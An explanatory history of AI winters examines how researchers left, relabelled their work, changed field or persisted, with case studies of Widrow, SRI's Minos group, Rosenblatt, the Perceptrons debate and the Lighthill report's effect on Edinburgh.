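# How researchers left, relabelled or persisted in AI winters and other stalled fields, and what this suggests about AI alignment

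## What is an AI winter, and what counts as researchers leaving a field?

An AI winter is a period when funding for artificial intelligence research, and interest in it, fall sharply. The phrase plays on "nuclear winter" and spread after a 1984 conference panel that McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published as *The Dark Ages of AI*. Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, lists the usual signs: research money dries up, companies shut their pilot projects, articles appear on why the technology failed, and grant applicants replace the term AI with "decision support" or "optimization". Most histories count two winters, one in the mid-1970s and one beginning in the late 1980s, although the historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the earlier one did not happen.

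It is hard to trace what happened to researchers who stopped using the term "AI". If researchers respond to a winter by renaming their work, their paper titles and job titles change too, and a historian who counts by those labels will undercount the people who stayed in the field.

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Its methods are still imperfect. If they seemed to stop improving, how many people kept working on the problem would depend on choices like those researchers made in earlier stalled fields.

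### Symbolic AI, expert systems and connectionism

For most of this period, AI meant symbolic AI, in which programs reason using explicit symbols and hand-written rules. A programmer writes down facts in a form the computer can manipulate ("block A is on block B") and rules for drawing conclusions from them, and the program searches for a chain of steps that leads to the goal. Four AI researchers were among the early winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize: Marvin Minsky, Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and John McCarthy. All four favoured symbolic AI.

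An expert system is a symbolic program that imitates specialists' decisions by applying rules collected from them. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the procedure. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote candidate rules, loaded them into a general-purpose reasoning program and ran test cases. When an answer was wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules back to the faulty one and corrected it with the specialist. The best-known commercial example, XCON, worked out how to configure computers ordered from the manufacturer DEC, and its first release had 480 rules.

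Connectionism, also called neural-network research, builds AI from networks of simple connected units whose connection strengths are learned. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains, each unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds into it by the strength (the "weight") of that connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, which might convert it to a value between 0 and 1. If two active units, each at 1, feed a third through weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 0.3. To train the network, a researcher shows it an example, compares its output with the desired one, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The researcher doesn't write any rules, and nobody can point to a single weight that holds a particular piece of knowledge.

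Symbolic AI and neural networks had largely separate research communities, which makes it harder to say who left "AI". By the 1980s, the field's leaders had defined AI so thoroughly around symbols that its main textbooks left out neural networks or dismissed them in a line or two. Much of the work on learning from data happened in engineering and psychology departments, where it was called pattern recognition or other names. Someone who had trained neural networks since 1960 might no longer have counted as an AI researcher by 1980, even if their job and research topic had stayed the same.

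### The episodes in order

- 1966: ALPAC, a scientific panel sponsored by the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, issued a damning report on machine translation, and American funding for the subject dried up. Neural-network research was also losing ground in this decade. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *La revanche des neurones*, a history of the rivalry between the two approaches, date the dominance of symbolic work from the early 1960s.
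- 1973: Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, wrote a report for Britain's Science Research Council that opposed funding for a general science of machine intelligence. In the same year, by Haigh's account, the US Congress barred ARPA, the defence research agency that paid for much of early AI, from supporting work without a direct military purpose. The agency became DARPA, with a D for "Defense", in the early 1970s.
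- Late 1980s: the market for expert systems collapsed. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up its flagship attempt to build a self-driving military vehicle.
- Mid-1990s to 2000s: interest stayed low. Neural networks enjoyed a flurry of attention in the mid-1990s and then remained marginal until the 2010s, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and investment returned soon afterwards.

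Historians and practitioners disagree about when the later winter ended. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) places it in the late 1980s and early 1990s, while Senator extends it to the mid-1990s and Haigh calls it a two-decade slump. They probably disagree partly because they use different evidence. Senator follows the succession of techniques, and new ones were emerging from laboratories by the mid-1990s. Haigh looks at how often books mention AI, which was still falling in 2010, and at the Turing Award, which no AI researcher won between 1995 and 2010. The pattern also varied by country. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

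### Money, belief and jobs

"The field collapsed" can mean that funding, belief in the approach, or the job market disappeared. Writers on AI winters often don't distinguish between these losses, which sometimes happened together but can also happen separately.

Funding for a field can fall even when people still believe in the research. Haigh attributes Congress's restrictions on ARPA's grants to a Vietnam-era worry that the military had too much power over university research. A researcher who lost a contract for that reason had no new evidence about whether the work was sound.

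Researchers can stop believing in an approach while it is still funded. Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a celebrated program of the early 1970s that answered typed questions about a simulated table of toy blocks. He later said that its demonstration dialogue had been carefully scripted and that the program never worked reliably even in its tiny world. He moved into software design and the study of how people use computers. Losing belief may also be reasonable. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar propose that an approach is in a "winter regime" when at least two of three limits apply at once, given realistic data and computing power: it cannot represent the answer, nobody can compute the answer in practical time, and there are too few examples to learn it from. They add that no theorem caused a winter by itself. Their definition is useful here because it describes a field that has stalled whether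 or not anyone has noticed or cut its budget.

The job market is also a separate matter because it includes jobs outside research. In the mid-1980s, a few months of AI experience could secure a well-paid job, and Roger Schank of Yale complained at the 1984 panel that doing science was "the least appealing job on the market right now". By his account, the boom was drawing people out of research. When the bust came, the company jobs disappeared, which removed some of the incentive to leave research.

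Each kind of collapse probably affects different people. A grant cut first affects researchers whose salaries come from grants. A tenured professor can keep their job through a grant cut, but may change topic if they stop believing in the old one. A collapse in commercial hiring directly affects people who work in companies, while for university researchers it mostly removes the option of moving to industry.

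### Four things a researcher can do

Leaving research means taking a job that is not research. Changing field means staying in research but moving to other problems, often with the same methods. Relabelling means continuing much the same work under a different name. Persisting means continuing the same work with the same aims after support has gone. Winograd changed field. Some company teams relabelled their work, and programs that applied hand-written rules went from being called "expert systems" in the 1980s to "business logic" in the 1990s. Doug Lenat persisted with Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge as symbols, which moved to a private company in 1994 when the consortium housing it began to fall apart, and continued there.

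Suppose that in 1988 a researcher named Ruth builds expert systems for medical diagnosis at a university. She belongs to an AI society and publishes two papers a year with "expert system" in the title. Then her grant ends. The table shows what a historian would find in three kinds of record a few years later.

| What Ruth does | University staff list | AI society's membership roll | Papers with "expert system" in the title |
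|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves research: she manages billing software for a hospital | Her name is gone | She may keep paying dues for years out of habit | None, once papers already in press are out |
| Changes field: she applies her methods to genetics in the same department | Her name is still there | She probably lets her membership lapse and joins a genetics society | None |
| Relabels: she builds the same programs and calls them "clinical decision support" | Her name is still there | She probably stays | None |
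| Persists: she continues without a grant | Her name is there if the university pays her, gone if the grant did | She stays | Fewer, because she can no longer pay students |

The paper count would give a historian the same zero for three quite different careers. The staff list is better at catching people who leave research altogether, but it doesn't distinguish a Ruth who has changed field from one who has only changed her vocabulary. If the grant paid her salary, the list may also lose her while she is still working on the old problem somewhere else. To tell the four cases apart, someone has to follow named people from post to post and read what they wrote, or ask them.

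Published counts have this weakness. Cardon and colleagues built their chronology from keyword searches of the Web of Science, a large index of academic publications. Their symbolic collection holds 65,522 publications that matched terms such as "expert system", "lisp" and "prolog" (the last two are programming languages popular in AI), and their connectionist collection holds 106,278 that matched terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning". A paper on business rules that used none of the listed terms would be in neither. By their measure, connectionism was clearly dominant again from the mid-1990s, whereas Haigh describes neural networks as marginal for about another fifteen years. Both may be right, because the index covers many disciplines. An engineer who used a small network to predict wear in a machine part could count towards the revival even if neural networks had gained no standing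 in computer science.

Labels can also change much faster than people change fields. At a yearly conference on deployed AI applications, Senator found the word "expert" in the titles of eight of 21 papers in 1991, one of 19 in 1992 and five of 16 in 1993. Titles with "knowledge" rose from four to seven between 1991 and 1992. The numbers are small, but it seems unlikely that nearly all the expert-system builders left in one year and most of them came back the next.

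Interviews and memoirs avoid the problem of labels but introduce survivorship bias, the error of judging a choice only by the people for whom it worked out. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks when support was scarce and shared the 2018 Turing Award, so their reasons for persisting are well documented. Researchers who persisted with an idea that never worked have been asked about their reasons less often. Haigh makes the related point that the people most likely to give keynotes and write memoirs came from a handful of elite laboratories, which were also the places where cuts in DARPA money hurt most.

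### How a field shrinks when nobody hurries to leave

Even a perfect headcount would not settle how many people left, because the size of a field depends on arrivals as well as departures. Take the exit rate to be the number of people who leave in a year, as a share of those in the field at the start, and the entry rate to be the number who join, as a share of the same total. If N is the number of people now, then

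N(next year) = N × (1 − exit rate + entry rate)

A field can shrink after a funding cut even if its members are no more likely to leave than before. A field of 1,000 people with an annual exit rate of 8% and an entry rate of 20% loses 80 people, gains 200 and ends the year with 1,120. If the entry rate falls to 3% and the exit rate stays the same, the field still loses 80 people but gains only 30, and ends the year with 950. After ten years at those rates, the field would have about 600 people.

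A real exodus could also produce the total of 950. If entry stays at 20% but the exit rate rises to 25%, the field gains 200 people and loses 250. The field can even grow while more people leave. If 30% join and the exit rate doubles from 8% to 16%, membership still rises to 1,140. A change in total membership therefore doesn't show whether many or few people left.

The limited evidence on universities in the 1990s suggests that the AI winter mainly reduced the number of people entering the field. Haigh has seen no sign that established AI faculty moved to other areas of computer science in large numbers, but grants became harder to get, which reduced the openings for graduate students and for postdocs, who are researchers on short contracts after a doctorate. This is a historian's impression rather than a census of faculty, and it leaves out company teams, where the bust was much harsher.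 It also depends on when someone counts as a member of the field. A postdoc whose contract ended in 1991 and who found no other post in AI left the field if membership begins with the doctorate, but never entered it if membership begins with the first permanent job.

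## Why did most early neural-network researchers stop in the 1960s?

Three American groups ran the main neural-network projects of the early 1960s, and two of them had moved to other work by about 1967. Both had failed, after years of trying, to find a reliable way to train networks with more than one adjustable layer. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University then had much more success applying its learning rule to radio antennas. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) ran short of money and switched to symbolic AI. Frank Rosenblatt, the Cornell psychologist whose "perceptron" had started much of the excitement about neural networks, kept working on them with shrinking support until he died in 1971.

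Much of the evidence about their reasons comes from *Historical sociology of neural network research* (Olazaran Rodriguez, 1991), a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with Widrow, Rosen, three of Rosen's colleagues and two former officials of the Office of Naval Research, which paid for Rosenblatt's work. These interviews can't show how many researchers stopped. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, but twenty years later Minsky told Olazaran Rodriguez that there had been "maybe thousands of projects". The claim that "most" researchers stopped rests on what the best-known groups did and on a general memory that activity fell.

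### What one layer of weights can learn

Rosenblatt's Mark 1 perceptron had 400 input units (its "retina"), 512 intermediate units and eight output units. Fixed, random connections ran from the retina to the intermediate units. Only the weights between the intermediate and output units could change, so it counts as a single-layer perceptron.

Each output unit compares the weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. For a unit with only two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of them 0 or 1, the sum is

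s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The unit outputs 1 if s is greater than the threshold θ, and 0 otherwise.

Widrow's version of this unit was the adaline. Soon after he arrived at Stanford in 1959, according to Stanford Magazine's *Trailblazer of Computers That Learn*, he and his first graduate student, Marcian "Ted" Hoff, invented a rule for setting its weights. They called it least mean squares, or LMS. After each example, every weight changes by this amount:

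change in wᵢ = η × (d − s) × xᵢ

Here d is the output the trainer wants, s is the sum before the threshold, xᵢ is the input on that connection and η is a small number that sets the step size. The rule treats the threshold as one more weight, w₀, on an input that is always 1, so the unit only compares s with 0.

Suppose w₀, w₁ and w₂ are 0, 0.5 and −0.2, both inputs are on and d is 1. The sum is 0.3, so the error is 0.7. With η at 0.1, each of the three weights rises by 0.07, which brings the sum for this example to 0.51. If an input had been off, its weight would have stayed the same, because it contributed nothing to the error.

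LMS works because it moves the weights downhill on the squared error, (d − s)². Since s is only a weighted sum, the average squared error over all the examples is shaped like a bowl, with no higher low points to get stuck in, and small enough steps lead close to the lowest point. Rosenblatt's rule used the output after the threshold and made corrections of a fixed size. He showed that if any set of weights could do a task, his rule would find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

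Some tasks have no such weights. The standard example is exclusive-or, where the unit should output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is on. Each combination of inputs puts a condition on the weights.

| x₁ | x₂ | Desired output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The first condition requires θ to be zero or more, so 2θ ≥ θ and therefore w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four, however long the training lasts.

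*30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) explains that a single unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two on-off inputs. The exceptions are exclusive-or and its opposite. As the number of inputs grows, the proportion of functions a single unit can compute becomes very small.

### Why nobody could train the second layer

Researchers knew how to set a network's weights by hand so that it computed exclusive-or. The network needs an intermediate, or "hidden", unit that switches on only when both inputs are on and connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. Each input also connects directly to the output unit with a weight of 1, and the output unit fires when its total input exceeds 0.5. With one input on, the total is 1, so the output unit fires. With both on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off.

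Researchers lacked a rule by which a network could learn its hidden units' weights from examples. LMS needs a desired output for each unit it adjusts, but a trainer knows only what the final output should be, not what each hidden unit should have done. The units' sharp threshold made this worse. A small change to a hidden unit's weights usually leaves its output unchanged, so the final error doesn't show which direction would help. Backpropagation, the training method that became popular in the 1980s, avoids this problem by replacing the threshold with a smooth curve.

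Widrow's students partly got around the problem with the "madaline", a machine that combined the outputs of several adalines by a fixed majority vote. If three of five adalines vote −1 when the right answer is +1, the training rule adjusts only the one of those three whose sum is closest to changing sign. This works because the designer knows how the second layer, the vote, behaves. In 1962 Widrow also described a procedure for adjusting both layers, and reported good results with three adalines in the first and one in the second. But he had no guarantee like the one for a single layer, and he later said the group had never found a general rule.

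Publications from the 1960s support these explanations, which people gave in 1989, after backpropagation had made neural networks fashionable again. By then everyone knew that the field had lacked a way to train the intermediate layers, and hindsight could have exaggerated its importance. But J. K. Hawkins had already used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of one layer in a 1961 review, where he reported that nobody had a general method for training intermediate layers. Rosenblatt included the same gap in a list of fifteen open problems in 1962, and Nils Nilsson of the SRI group described it in a 1965 book. Rosenblatt was more pessimistic about another problem, how to pick out a figure from its background.

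### Widrow's group moves to antennas and filters

Widrow's laboratory built a madaline with 1,000 adjustable weights in the early 1960s and used it to study pattern recognition. Progress then slowed. Widrow told Olazaran Rodriguez that he switched to other work mainly because he could not find a way to train several layers: "I couldn't imagine anything to do it."

At about the same time, the group found that LMS could control an antenna. An adaptive antenna combines the signals from several receiving elements, giving each a weight. LMS adjusts the weights so that the antenna stays sensitive in the chosen direction and becomes less sensitive in the direction of any interference, including deliberate jamming. Widrow described the device as a single neuron without the threshold, which explains why the earlier difficulty did not arise. The antenna needs a good weighted sum, which LMS provides,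 and it doesn't have to sort its inputs into classes that one straight line can't separate.

In *Neural Nets for Adaptive Filtering and Adaptive Pattern Recognition*, Widrow and Winter explain that an adjustable sum becomes an adaptive filter when its inputs are successively delayed copies of one signal, and an artificial neuron when its output passes through a threshold. Others soon made money from the filters. At Bell Laboratories, R. W. Lucky's team used them to correct distortion on telephone lines, and by Widrow's account a modem with such a filter could send four times as much data down the same line. Stanford University's obituary of Widrow (2025) notes that the filters also made heart and brain monitoring clearer.

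In the terms used earlier, Widrow changed field. He kept the mathematics but gave up the aim of building a machine that learns to recognise patterns. His group also did some relabelling. "Adaline" originally stood for "adaptive linear neuron", but after neural networks fell out of favour the group replaced "neuron" with "element". Olazaran Rodriguez calls the change tactical. It may also have had a scientific motive, since Widrow and Lehr recall the neurobiologist David Hubel pointing out that an adaline includes more than a nerve cell does, such as the mechanism for training it.

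The date of the switch is less certain than the reasons for it. Widrow remembered Hoff's departure for Intel, in "about 1965 or 1966", as a turning point for the laboratory, but Intel was not founded until 1968, according to PBS. In his *Silicon Genesis* interview, Hoff recalls that Robert Noyce, who was starting the company, telephoned him early that year. Hoff had worked on adaptive systems as a research associate at Stanford since finishing his doctorate in 1962, according to the Computer History Museum's *Ted Hoff*.

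Widrow was therefore wrong by two or three years about when Hoff, a close colleague, left. Either the group turned away from neural networks in 1965 or 1966 and Hoff's departure wasn't the cause, or his departure was the turning point and the group carried on longer than Widrow remembered. The first seems more likely, because Widrow and his colleagues published their work on adaptive antennas in 1967, before Hoff left. But the group may not have stopped all at once. The National Inventors Hall of Fame describes Hoff as continuing with neural networks until 1968, although it uses "adaptive systems" and "neural networks" interchangeably, so he may have been working on filters by then.

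### SRI replaces its neural network with a robot

The SRI project began after Rosenblatt visited in about 1959, looking for engineers who could make better adjustable weights than the motor-driven ones in his machine. Rosen and his colleague Ted Brain got Army funding in 1960 and built Minos. Its 100 lenses made copies of an image, and each copy passed through a different mask onto a photocell. The photocells' readings became 100 on-off inputs, which fed 66 units through 6,600 magnetic weights. Minos had more adjustable weights than any other neural-network machine of the period.

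The group's recorded results with Minos were modest. In one early test, the group trained it on 75 slides of military map symbols in 15 categories. After 75 passes through the slides, it still misclassified about five per pass. Training then stopped because the projector broke. The group had no computer for simulating other designs until June 1964.

Rosen told Olazaran Rodriguez that "it was getting harder to do a little more each time." Money was also running out, and the second Army contract ended in January 1966. Nilsson still expected neural networks to be useful one day, but thought the group had gone about as far as it could. Meanwhile, symbolic AI was making progress on machine vision, which SRI cared about. In 1963 Larry Roberts of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had written a program that turned photographs of blocks into line drawings and matched them to stored knowledge about shapes.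 Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who worked on pattern recognition at SRI, were impressed by this approach.

Symbolic AI also had a richer sponsor. The historian James Fleck estimates that ARPA supplied about three-quarters of American AI funding in the decade from 1964. ARPA concentrated its money on a few symbolic laboratories. To join them, the SRI group had to learn new methods, so they hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP. With ARPA's support they built Shakey, a mobile robot that used a television camera, an internal model of its surroundings and a planning program to find its way among large blocks. It could carry out simple errands such as taking a block from one room to another.

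Rosen remembered three or four months of meetings to choose a new project, then a year and a half to two years persuading ARPA, where some people disliked perceptrons and knew the group's history. Hart remembered the robot project as starting in 1966. If both are right, the group was looking for a new project by about 1964, long before its Army contract ended. But Rosen may have exaggerated the delay, or Hart may have been thinking of the planning stage. Either way, running out of money was probably only part of the group's reason for leaving.

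Rosen, Nilsson and Duda stayed at the same institute and kept studying how machines perceive, but their methods, their sponsor and the research community around them all changed. A staff list would show hardly any of these changes. Changing direction as a group probably made it easier. Rosen said ARPA's officials had doubts about the group's background but could see that it had "a crew of very able people".

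### Why Rosenblatt stayed

Rosenblatt faced the same technical problems and had at least as much trouble with money. The Office of Naval Research was his main and possibly only sponsor. Marshall Yovits, who had handled the grant, told Olazaran Rodriguez that the office seldom paid for large projects, and that Rosenblatt never received a military security clearance because he had taken part in a peace movement during the Korean War. Marvin Denicoff, another official, put the office's typical grant at $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt tried to get larger sums from ARPA and the National Science Foundation but failed. Denicoff thought this was because Rosenblatt could not promise a practical result.

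Accounts differ on when Rosenblatt lost his funding. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt's attempts to raise more money had failed well before 1969. Richard O'Brien, who ran biology at Cornell, said after Rosenblatt's death that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until recently. O'Brien blamed the loss on the Mansfield Amendment, which limited military research money to work with direct military relevance. Both accounts could be true if Rosenblatt first failed to get a large grant and then lost the smaller ones.

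Rosenblatt responded by spreading his effort across several projects. He tested whether memories could pass from one rat to another, and worked on a way to detect planets around other stars from changes in the stars' light. He also kept building perceptrons. He intended the last one, Tobermory, to see, hear and speak, and named it after a talking cat in a short story by Saki. Its parts filled a large room at Cornell. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday, so nobody knows whether he would have continued through the 1970s.

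All three groups met the same obstacle, so it can't by itself explain why one of them stayed. Nor can the loss of funding, which pushed SRI out but did not make Rosenblatt give up. The groups differed more in how attractive their alternatives were. Widrow had a working application that needed no breakthrough. SRI had an approach with a wealthy sponsor and some recent success in machine vision. Even from Widrow's own account, it is hard to tell how much he was driven by the obstacle and how much by the alternative. He blamed the switch on his failure to train several layers, but in the same interview he described being delighted by one line of work and frustrated by another: "So guess which direction you are going?"

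Rosenblatt's aim of understanding the brain may also have made it harder for him to leave. Widrow once took an adaline to Cornell and gave it a small problem that the Mark 1 then struggled to learn. He argued that the random connections in Rosenblatt's machine were useless. Rosenblatt kept them because he believed the human retina was wired the same way. An engineer who wanted a useful learning rule could apply it to telephones and antennas, but Rosenblatt would not have learned much about the brain from those. This is a guess based on three cases, and in Rosenblatt's case it relies on what colleagues and sponsors said about him, since he left no interview explaining why he stayed.

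### Did *Perceptrons* drive people out?

The popular explanation is that Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* killed the field. Minsky is often given the credit, although Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* also points to cuts in government funding. Papert had mixed feelings about the fame. In The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, he compares the standard history to a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, in which he has a part.

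The book came out too late to explain why Widrow and the SRI group left. By then, SRI had been working on its robot for about three years, and Widrow's group had moved to antennas. Widrow thought the book was good mathematics, but he called the limits it proved for perceptrons "pretty much irrelevant", because his laboratory had already been studying more complicated networks than those the book analysed.

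Minsky and Papert's proofs concerned perceptrons with one adjustable layer in which each intermediate unit was connected to only a small part of the retina. They showed that such a perceptron can't tell whether the number of active points is odd or even, because that requires at least one intermediate unit connected to every point. Deciding whether a figure is all in one piece also requires units with connections to more and more points as the retina grows. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment" that extending their analysis to networks with several adjustable layers would be "sterile", and called for research to confirm or reject it. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. He complained that Minsky and Papert had treated a "temporary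 handhold" as the finished structure.

Defenders of the popular explanation can reasonably answer the problem of dates by pointing out that the criticism was much older than the book. Minsky had attacked perceptrons in print in 1961 and had argued with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s. He and Papert began their joint study around 1963, partly because they thought neural networks were wasting research money. Early researchers confirmed to Olazaran Rodriguez that the arguments had affected the field by the mid-1960s. Minsky had also consulted for SRI a couple of times, and Rosen complained that he "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business".

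This makes it likely that Minsky's campaign contributed to the departures, but it is harder to show that the campaign was decisive. Widrow, Rosen and Nilsson explained their choices mainly by what had happened in their laboratories, and they had themselves run into the problem of training networks with several layers. The criticism may have mattered more to sponsors, who had less direct knowledge of the machines. Rosen's trouble with ARPA fits that explanation. Denicoff's account of Rosenblatt fits it less well, because Denicoff stressed the lack of practical results and a general tendency for money to move to newer subjects.

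The book probably had more effect on people who had not yet joined the field. In 1981 Minsky told the *New Yorker* that he and Papert had proved all the easy results themselves and "didn't leave anything for students to do". He exaggerated when he claimed that the next ten years passed without another significant paper, since Stephen Grossberg and others published work in the 1970s that neural-network researchers later reprinted as classics. But Grossberg, who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, remembered the book's "dampening effects".

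According to the blog 37steps, pattern-recognition engineers spent almost 25 years asking people who presented work on multilayer perceptrons whether they hadn't read Minsky and Papert. Presenters also faced the objection that a classifier with more features or parameters can perform worse when it has too few training examples. The engineers had good alternatives and, by this account, were glad of a reason to avoid a complicated subject.

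Readers had to go well beyond the proofs to reach that conclusion. *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that they did so because symbolic AI was becoming established and gained legitimacy from the idea that there was no serious alternative. If so, the book's reputation was partly a result of the field's decline. Nobody has counted how many students stayed away because of the book, and a student choosing a doctoral topic in 1970 would have had other reasons to avoid neural networks, since the best computers and most of ARPA's money for AI were going to the symbolic laboratories.

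## Did AI researchers leave after the Lighthill report of 1973?

Britain's main AI laboratory, at the University of Edinburgh, broke up in the years around the Lighthill report, but its best-known members stayed in research. Some continued the same work at other universities, some moved into neighbouring subjects, and a few carried on at Edinburgh with little money. Quarrels inside the laboratory explain several of the departures at least as well as the report does. It is hard to find any fall in the number of AI researchers outside Britain. SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), nearly tripled its membership between 1973 and 1978.

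### Why the research council wanted a report

The Science Research Council was the main funder of scientific research in British universities, and one of its grants had helped to set up the Edinburgh laboratory. In September 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill to assess AI, including "its achievements, its practitioners, its promise and its needs", according to the Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of Lighthill's papers, *LIGHTHILL, (Michael) James*. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow and had never worked on AI. He spent about two months reading and consulting researchers. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from the same papers that he charged £491.40 for 39 days' work.

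The council had several reasons to want an outside opinion. It was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer, the DEC-10, which most AI researchers in the United States used. It had also heard that Edinburgh's senior staff were quarrelling. In *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007), Jim Howe, who was a member of the laboratory at the time and later ran it, presents the invitation to Lighthill as the council's reaction to those quarrels.

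The report was less independent than it looked. Agar concludes from the archives that the council gave Lighthill a "preliminary steer". Haigh goes further in Communications of the ACM, writing that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh laboratory. But Agar also found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. He may therefore have needed little steering, and if the council wanted a sceptical answer, it could get one by choosing him.

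### What Lighthill objected to

The council published Lighthill's survey together with four replies, in a volume by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), the *Lighthill Report*. Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories:

- Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines that do a useful job such as reading printed characters.
- Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and human psychology.
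- Category B, for "bridge" and "building robots", lay between them. It covered programs and machines that imitated human skills such as conversation, hand-eye coordination or common-sense problem solving, usually in a tiny artificial world, without doing anything useful there.

Lighthill thought that A and C had made respectable progress, though much less than researchers had promised. He was far more discouraged about B. His view of B threatened the whole subject, because he saw B as the only reason to treat factory automation (A) and brain modelling (C) as one field.

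His main technical argument concerned the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as its problem gets larger. Suppose a robot can choose from ten actions at each step. A computer that checks a million plans a second can check all 10¹⁰ ten-step plans in less than three hours, but it would need about 32 years to check all the fifteen-step plans. A programmer can avoid this by adding rules of thumb about the task. If the rules leave only two sensible actions at each step, there are 32,768 fifteen-step plans.

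Lighthill accepted that such rules worked, and he praised DENDRAL, a program that used detailed chemical knowledge to infer a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. But he argued that the intelligence in these programs came from people, who had to supply it again for every new kind of problem. On this view, DENDRAL's success was no reason to expect a general-purpose problem solver.

Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and the published version omits his comments on particular British projects. He forecast that AI would split up over the next 25 years. Automation researchers would move closer to engineers, and brain modellers to psychologists and neurobiologists, while category B would lose prestige and then money. He acknowledged that decisions by the council he was addressing could greatly influence the British part of the field, so the council could help to make his forecast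 come true. The forecast implied that researchers in category B would do better to change field, but it could come true without anyone leaving research.

### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, answered that the B should stand for basic research. He thought it had its own aim, to find general principles behind intelligent behaviour, and that work in A and C would struggle without it. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of the Edinburgh laboratory's senior members, largely agreed with Lighthill. Michie defended the laboratory's work and asked for better computers. Agar's notes list letters to Flowers from Nils Nilsson and ten colleagues at SRI and other American institutions in May 1973, and from Charles Rosen in June. Nilsson and Rosen had both given up neural networks for symbolic AI a few years earlier.

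In the best-known reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974), John McCarthy objected that Lighthill's categories had no place for what should be AI's main activity, the study of problem solving in its own right. Chess, for instance, seems to require looking ahead at possible moves whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. A researcher could study how to do that without building a useful product or a model of the brain. He also denied that the combinatorial explosion was a recent disappointment, since AI researchers had known about it from the beginning and "heuristic" was their usual word for a device that reduces it.

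McCarthy's review defended AI only in part. He complained that many researchers got a computer to do something new and then published the fact without explaining how the program worked. He rated the field "only moderately successful" and wished that inventors of general schemes for intelligence would be more guarded about their hopes. He and Lighthill therefore agreed that progress had been slow, but they disagreed about whether AI had a subject of its own. A robot builder who moved to engineering or psychology would lose little if Lighthill was right, but would be giving up the question that had brought them into AI if McCarthy was right.

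### Where Edinburgh's researchers went

Michie started a small research group in 1963. He then persuaded Richard Gregory, a psychologist, and Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had become interested in memory, to join him from Cambridge. They already disagreed about the purpose of AI when they arrived, because Michie wanted to learn how to design intelligent robots while the other two wanted to use computers to understand the mind.

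Gregory left for Bristol in 1970, more than a year before Flowers approached Lighthill. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that Gregory had obtained money from the Medical Research Council for a new laboratory there. Gregory had been doing much of the Edinburgh department's routine administration. After he left, his colleagues, who were already competing for computer time, disagreed about who should take it over.

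Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex, Britain's other main centre for AI, in 1974. Bushell thinks Longuet-Higgins's refusal to defend the department probably hastened the move. His reply to Lighthill had introduced the term "cognitive science" for the kind of work he valued, and he preferred that label to AI for the rest of his career. He didn't depend on the council for his salary, because he held a Royal Society research professorship from 1968 until he retired in 1988.

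In a 1982 letter quoted in Agar's notes, Lighthill blamed both departures on difficulties with Michie. He had an interest in saying so, because he was defending the effects of his report. But Howe, who took over Gregory's group, also recalls serious intellectual disagreements and growing disharmony among the founders. Longuet-Higgins already had reasons to leave, though the report may have prompted him to do so.

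Michie persisted. After an internal review in 1974, the university created a single Department of Artificial Intelligence and put Michie in a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit. He was still disputing Lighthill's qualifications in the 1980s. He took early retirement in 1982 and helped found the Turing Institute in Glasgow the next year.

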